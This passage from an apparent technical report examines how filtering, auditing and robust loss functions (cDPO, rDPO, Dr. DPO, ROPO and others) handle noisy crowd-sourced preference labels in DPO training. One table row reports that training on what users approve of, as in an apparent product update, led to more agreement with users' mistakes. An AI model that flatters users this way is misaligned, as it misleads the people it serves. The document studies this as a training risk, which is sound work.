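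At a given noise rate, purely random label flips, flips concentrated on close pairs and the mistakes of an inaccurate reward model all did about the same harm. Raising β to strengthen regularisation generally failed to reduce the harm and sometimes made it worse.

Chowdhury and colleagues report less detailed measurements. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs. The average reward for its reviews was 0.99 with clean labels. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.88 after 1,000. This drop is smaller than the T5 results might suggest, but writing a positive review is an easy task.

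In 2025, Cai and Li simulated two populations with low noise rates, about 9% and 12.5%. Without filtering, the noisier labels led to a win rate 5 points lower on UltraFeedback prompts but made no difference on HelpSteer3 prompts.

All these experiments added artificial errors to a reward model's labels. Real contributors also make shared mistakes, which don't cancel out as the dataset grows. A noise rate of 20% could therefore do more harm in a crowd-sourced dataset than these results suggest.

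### What happens when the threshold moves

The best threshold depends partly on which errors the check can detect. Gao and colleagues filtered their noisy pairs by confidence, the probability under the Bradley–Terry model that the better-scoring response wins. A threshold of 0.8 removed pairs whose scores differed by less than 1.39, which made up more than half the data. When the errors were concentrated on pairs with close scores, this filtering improved the model on both tasks at every noise rate. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made the model worse.

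Confidence filtering did not help with random flips. A careless click is as likely on an easy pair as on a close one, so removing the close pairs leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged. Checking whether the scores agree with the label would catch more of these mistakes. The experiment overstates how well the filter would work in practice, because the filter's scores came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no real team has a perfect scorer.

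The best threshold also depends on how many contributors are careless. Cai and Li varied the share of users they kept and found that a moderate cut worked best for each population. Keeping 80% of users worked best when average attentiveness was 0.75, and a stricter cut worked better when it was 0.5. The n(1 − 2ε)² guide also gives a stricter cut for the second population, but even with perfect knowledge of attentiveness, it would remove only about 1% of users in the first and 8% in the second.

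Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30% of pairs, which they say matches the known noise rate in datasets such as HH-RLHF. The table shows the average reward after they removed the pairs with the smallest reward gaps.

| Pairs removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
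| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

The highest reward falls within the recommended range on only two of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, every cut lowered the reward, and larger cuts lowered it more. GPT-4o gave the filtered models win-tie rates of 58–68% on that dataset, which is weak evidence of an improvement because ties count as successes. UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels may contain fewer random mistakes for a filter to remove, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

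Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation for the HelpSteer2 column than the threshold, because removing 10% of pairs cut the reward by 0.85 and removing the next 10% restored it. The other check in the same sweep, based on the difference in instruction-following difficulty, gave its highest reward at 10% on three of the four datasets. Together, these results don't support removing a standard percentage of pairs.

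A team can use the guide to pick two or three plausible thresholds and train models at each with several random seeds. For comparison, it should also train on random subsets of the same sizes as the filtered sets. It should measure the final result on data it didn't use to choose the threshold, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high.

### A threshold that rises during training

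A fixed threshold doesn't account for the model's own progress. A chosen response may be better than anything the model can write at the start of training but worse than its usual output a few passes later. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, compare each chosen response with what the model can currently produce. Their method, filtered DPO (fDPO), works as follows:

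1. Fine-tune the language model on example answers and train a reward model on the preference pairs.
2. At the start of each pass through the data, have the language model write one new response to every prompt.
3. Score the new response and the chosen response with the reward model, and drop the pair if the new response scores higher.
4. Train on the remaining pairs with DPO for one pass, then return to step 2.

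As the model improves, its new responses get harder to beat, and more pairs drop out permanently. The method compares reward scores only between responses to the same prompt. Unlike a fixed minimum score, it also tends to keep prompts that the model handles badly, as long as the chosen response is better than the model's attempt.

Each decision depends partly on luck because it uses a single new response. If a chosen response beats 90% of what the model writes, and the model doesn't improve, the pair has only a 59% chance of surviving five checks. Morimura and colleagues tried dropping a pair only when the new response won by some margin, but larger margins generally gave worse results, and a margin of zero worked best. In their tests, losing some good pairs seems to have done less harm than keeping mediocre ones.

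The main test of filtered direct preference optimisation (fDPO) used a dataset of mixed quality, in which the chosen response was the best of 16 in half of the pairs and the better of two in the other half. Over five runs, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with fDPO on this mixture did about as well on average as one trained with plain DPO on high-quality pairs alone.

They also built a dataset in which 25% of the responses came from HH-RLHF and the rest from a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o compared the trained models with that starting model:

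| Dataset | Plain DPO | fDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.3% | 62.8% |
| Harmlessness | 89.1% | 94.4% |

These are averages over three runs, and the gaps are several times larger than the reported standard errors. But a large reward model labelled the generated responses, so the experiments mostly test fDPO on poor responses and provide little evidence about careless contributors. The filter doesn't use the rejected response, so it would probably pass a flipped pair of two excellent responses, though it may still remove flipped pairs whose chosen response is poor.

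fDPO also takes more work than a fixed threshold. The team has to train a reward model and generate a new response for every remaining pair on every pass. On the mixed dataset, fDPO could make up to twice as many passes as plain DPO, although each pass covered fewer pairs. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a team with a larger model should treat the method as something to test.

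### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Crowd-sourced pairs often arrive in batches, and an expert can't check every pair. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) propose acceptance sampling in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*. An expert inspects a random sample from the batch, and the team accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of errors.

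Suppose the expert inspects 50 pairs and the limit is 5 errors. If the batch is much larger than the sample and has an error rate of p, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(50, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(50 − k), for k from 0 to 5

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs from 50.

| Error rate in the batch | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 15% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% |

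This plan suits a team that accepts 5% errors and wants to keep out batches with 20%. It rejects a good batch 4% of the time and accepts a bad one 5% of the time. Between those error rates, whether a batch passes depends largely on chance, and only a larger sample would make the result more dependable. If the sample is more than about a tenth of the batch, the team should use the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the expert never inspecting the same pair twice.

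If each bad batch has a 5% chance of being accepted, the share of accepted batches that are bad still depends on how many bad ones are submitted. If half the batches have 20% errors and half have 5%, about 5% of the accepted ones will be bad. If nine in ten batches are bad, that share rises to 31%. Drawing new samples from a rejected batch also raises the chance of accepting a bad one, since a batch with 20% errors has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The team should fix the batch before sampling it again, for instance by relabelling it or clarifying the instructions.

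Checking preference pairs is harder than checking factory parts because the expert may also be wrong. If the expert misjudges 5% of pairs at random, a batch with 5% errors will appear to have 9.5%, and its chance of passing drops from 96% to 66%. A second expert can check the apparent errors before the team rejects the batch. The expert should record ties and pairs of bad responses separately from wrong labels. All three may make a pair unusable, but ε in the guide covers only reversed labels.

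A team can often decide with fewer inspections by keeping a running total and checking it after each pair. The standard sequential test for error rates of 5% and 20% adds log(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, for every error and subtracts 0.17 for every correct label. With a 5% risk each of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting, the team accepts the batch when the total falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the total reaches +2.94. The team can therefore accept after eighteen correct labels in a row or reject after three errors in a row. On average, the test takes roughly 20 to 30 inspections when the true error rate is 5% or 20%, compared with 50 for the fixed sample.

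Klie and colleagues simulated this approach on a dataset for recognising names in text, in which 6.4% of sentences had errors. Under a strict plan that treated a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, the sequential test rejected the data after an average of 92 inspections, against 585 for a fixed sample. The saving was smaller for film reviews with a 2% error rate, which falls between those two rates, with an average of 462 inspections against 682. To limit the number of inspections in such cases, they recommend ending the test at the fixed plan's sample size and applying that plan's acceptance limit.

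### How precise an audit is

A 50-pair audit gives only a rough estimate of a batch's error rate. If an expert finds exactly 5 errors, the batch passes, but the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 3% to 22%. A team that wants to use the n(1 − 2ε)² guide, or publish a noise rate with its dataset, needs a larger audit.

Suppose an audit finds 48 errors in 400 pairs. The estimate is 12%, and the usual formula gives a margin of

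1.96 · √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 0.032

or about 3 percentage points either way, so the interval is 8.8% to 15.2%. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval instead. Its lower end is the error rate at which an audit would find 48 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which an audit would find 48 or fewer 2.5% of the time. This gives 9.0% to 15.6%.

The two methods nearly agree here, but the usual formula is unreliable when errors are rare. With 1 error in 50 pairs, the formula gives an interval of −1.9% to 5.9%, while the exact interval is about 0.1% to 10.6%. With no errors in 50, the formula gives a margin of zero, which would mean the whole batch is free of errors, but the exact interval allows an error rate of up to 7%.

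Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many pairs, unless the batch is small. If the 400 pairs came from a batch of 1,000, the expert would have seen two-fifths of it, and the margin would shrink to about 2.5 points.

The uncertainty also affects the choice of threshold. At a noise rate of 12%, 7,000 pairs are worth about 4,000 clean ones, but the exact interval runs from about 3,300 to 4,700. An audit of this size can show that one threshold is far better than another, but it can't detect a 10% difference.

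The audit sample has to be random. If the expert looks only at pairs that a reward model flagged, the error rate will depend more on how the reward model chose them than on the quality of the dataset. When several pairs share a prompt, it is safer to sample prompts and inspect one pair from each, since a confusing prompt can produce several errors at once.

Auditing pairs just below the threshold is also worthwhile. Suppose the accepted pairs have a noise rate of 12%, so that under the guide a pair should be dropped only if its chance of being wrong exceeds 31%. An expert inspects 100 pairs that narrowly failed and finds 20 wrong labels, with an exact interval of 13% to 29%. The whole interval is below 31%, so by the guide the threshold is too strict. Since the guide may undervalue filtering for ordinary DPO, the team should try a looser threshold in a training run before adopting it. If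 most of the correctly labelled rejects concern one subject or come from a few contributors, the team should examine how the check handles those pairs instead of lowering the threshold for everyone.

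## Keeping doubtful pairs at reduced weight

An acceptance threshold gives full influence to a pair just above it and none to a pair just below it. A team can instead keep both pairs and adjust how strongly each affects training. The n(1 − 2ε)² guide roughly estimates the benefit. Under it, the best weight for a pair is proportional to 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that its label is wrong. The weighted dataset is then worth the sum of (1 − 2q)² over its pairs. The table applies this to the earlier example of 10,000 pairs.

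| Pairs | Noise rate | Weight | Worth in clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 3,000 | 8% | 0.84 | 2,117 |
| Next 4,000 | 20% | 0.60 | 1,416 |
| Last 3,000 | 48% | 0.03 | 3 |

The total is 3,536 clean pairs, only 3% more than the 3,430 from keeping the best 7,000 at full weight, but 67% more than the 2,117 from keeping just the best 3,000. Weighting therefore mainly protects against a badly placed threshold. The team still needs to estimate q, which it can do from an assumed noise rate, contributors' votes or the model's loss.

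### Label smoothing

The simplest method assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. It mixes the loss for the label as given with a small share of the loss for the opposite label:

cDPO loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(u) − ε · log σ(−u)

Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO (cDPO). Because −log σ(−u) = −log σ(u) + u, the formula simplifies to the DPO loss plus ε · u, a small penalty on the margin. The weight on the pair becomes σ(−u) − ε.

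That weight reaches zero when σ(u) = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.2 means a margin of 1.39. Above this margin the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. This removes the main theoretical objection to DPO, that a single label could push the margin towards infinity.

But smoothing doesn't correct wrong labels. When a pair has many labels and a fifth of them are flipped, the margin under plain DPO already stops growing at 1.39. Adding cDPO with ε = 0.2 counts the same noise twice and lowers that limit to 0.75.

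### Correcting for a known noise rate

Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO so that its average over noisy labels equals the DPO loss on clean ones. Write L(u) for the DPO loss, a for the new loss on a correct label and b for the new loss on a flipped one. The loss can't depend on which label is correct, so the same two values have to work whichever response is better:

(1 − ε) · a + ε · b = L(u)

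(1 − ε) · b + ε · a = L(−u)

Solving for a gives the loss for any label, with u measured in the direction that the label points:

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(u) − ε · L(−u) ] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example with a margin of 0.5, the DPO loss was 0.474 for a correct label and 0.974 for a flipped one. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are

correct: (0.8 × 0.474 − 0.2 × 0.974) / 0.6 = 0.307

flipped: (0.8 × 0.974 − 0.2 × 0.474) / 0.6 = 1.141

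and their weighted average, 0.8 × 0.307 + 0.2 × 1.141, is 0.474 again. The next table compares the three losses on this pair. The last column is the average push towards the better response, which would be 0.378 under DPO with clean labels.

| Method | Loss (correct / flipped) | Weight (correct / flipped) | Average loss | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.474 / 0.974 | 0.378 / 0.622 | 0.574 | 0.178 |
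| cDPO | 0.574 / 0.874 | 0.178 / 0.422 | 0.634 | 0.058 |
| rDPO | 0.307 / 1.141 | 0.711 / 0.956 | 0.474 | 0.378 |

Despite its purpose, rDPO raises the weight on every pair by ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.33 at 20% noise. It relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the flipped ones. If a pair has only one label and no other pair covers the subject, nothing offsets a wrong label, and the margin grows faster than it would under DPO. The correction also makes results depend more on chance, because random flips spread a pair's loss 1 / (1 − 2ε) times as widely as under DPO, which is 1.67 times at 20% noise and 5 times at 40%.

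### Soft labels from votes

When several people label a pair, their votes say something about that pair in particular. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses a soft label, p̂, which can be the share of votes for the chosen response. cDPO can use it too, with p̂ in place of 1 − ε. The paper's own method, GDPO, replaces the chosen response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, and does the reverse for the rejected one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the DPO loss with a smaller margin:

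GDPO loss = −log σ( (2p̂ − 1) · u )

For a pair with five votes and a margin of 0.5, the weights are as follows.

| Vote | DPO | cDPO with p̂ | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| 4–1 | 0.378 | 0.178 | 0.255 |
| 3–2 | 0.378 | −0.022 | 0.095 |

At p̂ = 0.5, GDPO ignores the pair, whereas RGPO's consensus weights would leave it at half strength and cDPO would pull the margin back to zero. With any majority, however, GDPO keeps widening the margin without limit, though more slowly when the majority is small.

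The experiments trained a small PaLM 2 model. On a dataset of everyday plans, chosen to include many moderately confident labels, GDPO's answers beat GPT-4's 72% of the time, compared with 66% for DPO and 36% for cDPO. On summaries and dialogue, GDPO's win rate against a larger PaLM 2 model was 2 to 3 points higher than DPO's. cDPO was on average the best of the three at predicting which response the labeller would prefer, but it wrote worse answers. The paper's explanation is that cDPO faithfully reproduces the whole distribution of preferences, and the most likely response under that distribution can still be poor.

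The same larger PaLM 2 model supplied the soft labels and judged the answers, so nobody has yet shown that human votes work as well in this setting. Votes are also much coarser than a model's probabilities. If people are evenly divided about a pair, five votes still produce a majority, and 2p̂ − 1 averages 0.375 instead of zero. With one vote, p̂ is 1 and GDPO is identical to DPO.

### Using the model's own loss

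When each pair has only one vote, the weight has to come from elsewhere. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, take it from the pair's current loss. Their method, Dr. DPO, multiplies each pair's gradient by

e^(−loss / β′) / (the average of e^(−loss / β′) over the batch)

so pairs with a high loss count for less. In their toy example, two pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 2 and 0. At the recommended value of 1, they would be 1.42 and 0.58.

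With β′ = 1, the term e^(−loss) is σ(u), the probability the model assigns to the label. Multiplying it by DPO's own weight, σ(−u), gives the same result for u and −u. A flipped label therefore gets the same weight as a correct one at the same distance from zero, whereas DPO alone gives the flipped label more weight. A smaller β′ gives the flipped label less weight than the correct one.

Wu and colleagues present Dr. DPO as protection against the worst case, but its formula gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits, so it relies on high-loss labels being wrong. At the first step, every pair has the same loss and therefore the same weight. Later, Dr. DPO also gives less weight to correct labels that the model hasn't learned yet.

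Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, go further and alternate between reweighting and removal:

1. Train with a loss that gives less weight to labels that the model strongly contradicts. At a margin of −3, the weight is 0.39, compared with 0.95 under DPO.
2. Drop the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each dropped pair, sample new responses to the prompt and pair them with the two original responses, marking the originals as better. Add the new pair with the lowest loss to the dataset.
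4. Train again on the result.

The special loss also makes the filter more accurate. After training Llama-2-7B on summaries with flipped labels, Liang and colleagues found that flipped pairs made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest ROPO loss, but only about 34% of the fifth with the highest DPO loss. Their analysis suggests why DPO's loss does worse. If 30% of labels are flipped and people split 60–40 on the pairs, DPO's loss reliably identifies the flipped ones only when the model's preferences are within 4 percentage points of the values training would eventually reach.

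The third step keeps prompts that a plain filter would discard, but it always marks the model's own response as worse. When He and colleagues built every pair that way, their model ended up slightly worse than before DPO. ROPO builds only the replacement pairs that way, and these may be few enough to avoid the problem.

### Results with injected flips

Each 2024 paper found its own method best, so tests by competing teams are a useful check. Liang and colleagues tested cDPO and rDPO on two 7-billion-parameter models and three datasets, and Wu and colleagues tested them on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and HH-RLHF. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested Dr. DPO on a small Phi-3 model. The table shows each method's difference from plain DPO's win rate in percentage points, with Liang and colleagues' results averaged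 over all six combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Tested by | No added noise | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | Liang and colleagues | −5.4 | −2.7 (40%) |
| cDPO | Wu and colleagues | −2.9 | −3.3 (40%) |
| rDPO | Liang and colleagues | −1.9 | +3.7 (40%) |
| rDPO | Wu and colleagues | −2.2 | +4.5 (40%) |
| Dr. DPO | Kim and colleagues | +1.1 | +2.7 (30%) |

When no labels were deliberately flipped, rDPO did worse than DPO in all six of the comparisons by Liang and colleagues, and cDPO did worse in five. rDPO beat DPO in three of the six with 20% of labels flipped, and in all six with 40% flipped. So the correction seems to help only when the labels are quite bad. These results may slightly understate how well rDPO and cDPO work, because Liang and colleagues were proposing a competing method and had little reason to tune these two carefully.

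rDPO looks better in its inventors' hands. In the film-review test by Chowdhury and colleagues, rDPO still had an average reward of 0.99 after 1,000 steps with 40% of labels flipped, the same as DPO on clean labels. cDPO reached only 0.83, below plain DPO's 0.88. They had added the flips themselves, though, so they knew the noise rate, which a team with crowd labels doesn't.

Dr. DPO also did well in its own paper, with a win rate of 61.7% when 40% of the pairs were flipped, compared with 49.0% for DPO. Oddly, Dr. DPO reached only 56.7% without added flips, so the exact size of the gain is somewhat uncertain. Wu and colleagues checked that Dr. DPO had moved the model no further from the reference model than DPO had, which is a good control because a loss with larger weights may raise the win rate simply by changing the model more.

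ROPO's own results are striking. Averaged over the six combinations, flipping 40% of labels cut DPO's win rate from 65.3% to 55.3%, but ROPO's only from 74.9% to 73.0%. ROPO also samples new responses, which DPO doesn't, and this may explain part of its lead on the original labels. Adding its parts one at a time to Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback gave these win rates:

| Method | No flips | 40% flips |
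|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6% | 82.7% |
| ROPO's loss | 89.2% | 86.3% |
| Plus filtering | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Plus new responses | 91.1% | 87.7% |

Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but in these figures the new loss helped more at 40% flips and the new responses helped more without flips. The first DPO figure is another team's published result, so the loss's 1.4-point deficit on its own may not mean much. In the soft-label experiments, which had no injected flips, ROPO's loss without the filter stayed within 1.3 points of DPO on all six datasets when the larger PaLM 2 model was the opponent.

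### DPO-PRO and CompassDPO

The models in those 2024 papers are now several generations old, and newer methods have not settled the question. Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO starts from a soft score q, such as the share of times an LLM judge prefers the first response. It assumes that the true preference could be anywhere within √(ρ · q(1 − q)) of q, where ρ sets the degree of caution, and trains on the value in that range that gives the highest loss.

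With ρ = 0.1, a score of 80% gives a range of 67% to 93%. If the model already favours the first response, training uses 67%. A score of 60% gives a range of 45% to 75%, which includes an even split, so training holds that pair's margin at zero. A yes-or-no label gives no range, so DPO-PRO can't help unless the team has a soft score for each pair.

On UltraFeedback, the best of three DPO-PRO settings won 43.2% of comparisons without noise and 35.2% with 30% noise, slightly below DPO's 43.8% and 36.2%. It beat DPO only at 60% noise, by 29.0% to 27.0%. The noise shifted every soft score instead of flipping some labels. At 60%, a true preference of 90% became 42%, so every pair pointed weakly in the wrong direction. This favours a method that holds back on weak preferences, but no team would knowingly train on such data.

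The second test used a maternal health programme in which 210 of 2,100 mothers can receive a call each week. The language model wrote the scoring rules for choosing whom to call. All four DPO-PRO settings beat DPO on an expert-designed reward, but the win rates were mixed. Adding 30% noise raised the reward for every fine-tuned method, including plain DPO. Kim and colleagues suspect that the LLM judge's labels were already very noisy and that the extra noise reduced overfitting. They may be right, but that would make the test a poor measure of robustness.

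In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) noticed that as DPO training went on, a small share of pairs came to supply most of the gradient. Their method, also called CompassDPO, uses two controls on how much single pairs can affect each batch. The first starts after 30% of training. It picks the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes in the loss for the opposite label, up to a limit on the total amount of mixing. This is cDPO with a separate ε for each pair, set to zero for most pairs. The second softly caps the highest losses in the batch, so that hard pairs still contribute to the gradient but can't dominate it.

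The main test used the original labels of PKU-SafeRLHF. These are average win rates over four models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, judged by GPT-4.1 mini:

| Method | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 65.7% |
| cDPO | 61.3% |
| rDPO | 73.2% |
| Dr. DPO | 78.2% |
| CompassDPO | 79.9% |

Liu, Yang and colleagues report that CompassDPO's advantage was clearest when they also flipped labels. On the original labels, Dr. DPO, which is simpler, achieved most of the same gain over DPO. This is the second time Dr. DPO has outperformed plain DPO in a competitor's tests, which makes it the best supported of these losses so far.

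Here rDPO beat DPO by 7.4 points without any added flips, the opposite of what Liang and colleagues found. The safety labels may contain more mistakes than the labels in that study. Or rDPO's larger weights may have pushed the models further towards refusing requests, which this dataset rewards. Comparing models at the same distance from the reference model would help separate these explanations.

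### Errors that cluster

rDPO is designed for labels flipped at random at a single rate, but crowd-sourced errors tend to come from particular people and subjects. Suppose contributors mislabel 65% of the pairs about chemistry, which make up a tenth of the dataset, and 15% of the rest. The overall noise rate is 20%, so a team might reasonably use rDPO with ε = 0.2.

If a share s of the labels on similar pairs favours the better response, plain DPO moves the model towards preferring that response with probability s. rDPO moves it towards a probability of (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

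| Subject | Labels that are right | DPO's target | cDPO's target | rDPO's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 35% | 35% | 41% | 25% |
| Everything else | 85% | 85% | 71% | More than 100% |

On chemistry, rDPO makes the model more confident in the wrong answers. On every other subject its target is impossible to reach, so the margin grows without limit. cDPO makes the model underconfident on most subjects, but it does the least harm where the majority is wrong.

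The same problem arises when people's tastes differ. If 70% of people prefer response A and nobody makes a mistake, rDPO with ε = 0.2 treats some of the minority's votes as errors and aims for 83%. Chowdhury and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4 on HH-RLHF's original labels and got the best results at 0.1, well below the 19–37% error rates reported for crowd workers. The best ε for training therefore has to be found by tuning, and it may be a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong.

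Dr. DPO and ROPO don't need a noise rate as an input, but they have the same problem. Once the model has learned the majority's mistakes about chemistry, the correct labels have a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight and ROPO may delete them.

A team that has gold questions or a large enough audit could give each contributor or subject its own ε, since the noise correction works on one label at a time. It should then leave out the division by 1 − 2ε. Otherwise, at a margin of 0.5, a correct label from someone who is wrong 45% of the time would get a weight of 4.9, about 11 times that of a correct label from someone who is wrong 5% of the time. RE-PO similarly gives each MultiPref contributor a reliability score, but a single score per person doesn't show how their reliability differs between subjects.

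### When to remove, reweight or do both

Reweighting only changes how strongly a pair affects the model. It can't fix a pair whose responses are both bad or whose prompt makes no sense, so the team should remove such pairs. The team should also remove pairs from suspected attacks, because 200 coordinated pairs at half weight still all push the model in one direction.

Reweighting suits pairs with two usable responses and a divided vote, especially on subjects where removing such pairs would leave few examples. GDPO is a natural choice for pairs with several votes, though the team will probably need a larger β than for DPO because the soft labels shrink the margin. In the test on everyday plans, GDPO worked best at β = 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. With one label per pair, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 is the easiest method to try, since it adds about one line of code and doesn't require a noise estimate.

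The two approaches also work together. In PrefCleanBench, cleaning the data helped even models trained with rDPO, which already corrects for label noise. This makes sense, because a filter removes a wrong label, whereas rDPO needs correct labels to cancel it out.

If the loss needs a noise rate, the team should filter first, then audit a random sample of the remaining pairs to choose ε. In the example of 10,000 pairs, filtering cut the noise rate from 25% to 15%, so using the old rate would add 0.50 to every rDPO weight instead of 0.21. Even a good audit leaves some doubt about how much to add. The earlier audit, with 48 errors in 400 pairs, is compatible with anything from 0.11 to 0.23.

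The team should also train a plain DPO model on the same filtered pairs. If the audit finds few errors, plain DPO may well perform better. During Dr. DPO training, the team should record the average weight for each subject and contributor. If pairs about chemistry end up with a tenth of the usual weight, Dr. DPO has in effect removed them, and someone should review them as they would pairs removed by a filter.

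## How acceptance rules change what the trained model does

An acceptance rule that removes wrong labels also changes the mix of preferences in the remaining pairs. Even when the rule lowers the noise rate, the trained model can write longer answers, refuse fewer harmful requests or suit fewer of its users. Average scores may not reveal these changes, because the LLM judges and reward models that produce them often favour the same traits as the rule.

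Few experiments have changed an acceptance rule, run DPO and then measured these effects, so much of the evidence is indirect.

| Acceptance rule | Likely effect on the model | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop disputed pairs | Stronger majority taste | Reward models, and DPO runs that varied the responses instead of the rule |
| Keep a pair only if a model agrees with the label | Style closer to that model's taste | DPO runs on pairs with uneven styles |
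| Accept whatever users approve of | More agreement with users' mistakes | A product update that used reinforcement learning |
| Correct votes against refusals | More refusals of harmful requests | A reward model |
| Drop pairs with two unsafe responses | Uncertain | Inference from the DPO loss |

### What an agreement threshold does to minority preferences

Suppose 70% of contributors usually prefer bullet points and 30% usually prefer paragraphs. Each group casts 90% of its votes for its usual choice, so bullet points get 66% of all votes. The table shows what DPO would learn from many such pairs under each rule for turning votes into labels. The last column gives the margin at which opposing labels cancel.

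| Labels used for training | Labels favouring bullet points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 66% | 0.66 |
| Majority of five votes | 78% | 1.27 |
| Only 5–0 and 4–1 votes | 90% | 2.22 |

In pairs about format, paragraphs get 34% of the votes but win only 10% of the pairs that the strictest rule accepts. The rule discards half of the format pairs but keeps 92% of the pairs on which 90% of both groups choose the same response. The accepted data therefore contains fewer pairs about format and exaggerates the majority's lead in those that remain.

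If a disputed pair is discarded, the model will probably keep whatever habit the reference model had on that question rather than become neutral, and those habits are narrower than people's preferences. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses, three of which the researchers had picked to reflect different values. These values ranged from traditional to secular on one scale, and from economic and physical security to personal autonomy on another.

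People's choices were spread widely over both scales in every country. The 21 language models in the study answered in English, and nearly all favoured secular values and autonomy. Their scores fell within a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. If a team drops the pairs on which people's values differ, its model will probably stay in that range.

The same researchers tested whether DPO could move two Llama models towards each end of the two scales. They used prompts from PRISM, a preference dataset, and a GPT-4o judge chose the response that better fitted the target value. When responses were sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as expected by chance. When one model was instructed to write four responses together that represented diverse values, the fine-tuning methods, including DPO, reached win rates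 of around 70–90%.

The usual sampling rarely produced a traditional response to compare with the others. On the survey's prompts, only 15% of sets of four responses contained one, against 60% when the model wrote all four together. The same judge labelled the pairs and scored the models, which probably inflates the win rates. But this was true for every dataset, so it can't easily explain why the win rates differed between datasets.

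This experiment changed the responses but not the acceptance rule, so applying its result to agreement thresholds is an inference. The inference is fairly safe, because if a filter removes most pairs that contain one traditional and one secular response, DPO has much the same problem as with a dataset that never included them.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

Dropping disputed pairs can be reasonable. Crowd workers often mislabel pairs, and dropping ties seemed to account for part of RGPO's gains over plain DPO. A single model also has to give some answer to each prompt, even when its users disagree. For safety, a team may want one policy for everyone, such as refusing whenever some contributors think the model should.

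The case against starts with the causes of disagreement, which *Diverging Preferences* categorised in samples of disputed pairs from two datasets. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
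| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that individual preferences explain most disagreements, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence more than 75% of them. That figure probably overstates how many votes were deliberate. The researchers inferred the causes from the responses without asking the contributors, and two responses can differ in length even when the contributor clicked the wrong button. The researchers agreed moderately with each other on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

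Repeated comparisons would give better evidence of why people disagree. If some people always choose paragraphs and others always choose bullet points, they disagree about taste. If people keep switching, the votes are mostly noise and the team loses little by dropping the pair.

Reward scores don't reliably show which pairs people disagree on, so a minimum reward margin isn't a reliable way to find or protect those pairs. In *Diverging Preferences*, a reward model trained on HelpSteer2's merged ratings gave an average reward gap of 1.57 between the two responses when people agreed, and 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions. When the researchers used small gaps to pick out disputed pairs, every standard reward model did slightly worse than chance. Models that predict a spread of ratings did better, with an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65 for the best versions, but they would still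 miss many disputed pairs.

Knowing which groups disagree also helps. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the traits that preference labels reward. A small neural network uses a few recurring features to summarise how the two responses in each pair differ, and a language model names each feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

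Applying the method to Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected, showed that individual contributors differed more over paragraphs versus lists than over any other trait. The average contributor favoured lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. This preference varied with age, education and gender, while views on answers about sustainability varied with country and politics. A rule that drops pairs because contributors disagree over format will therefore affect some groups more than others, even if the team never looks at anyone's background.

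One remedy is to apply the threshold within each group. In the example above, if five people from each group vote on a pair, at least four of the five in a given group will vote in that group's usual direction 92% of the time. The team can then drop pairs that divide people within a group and keep those on which only the groups differ.

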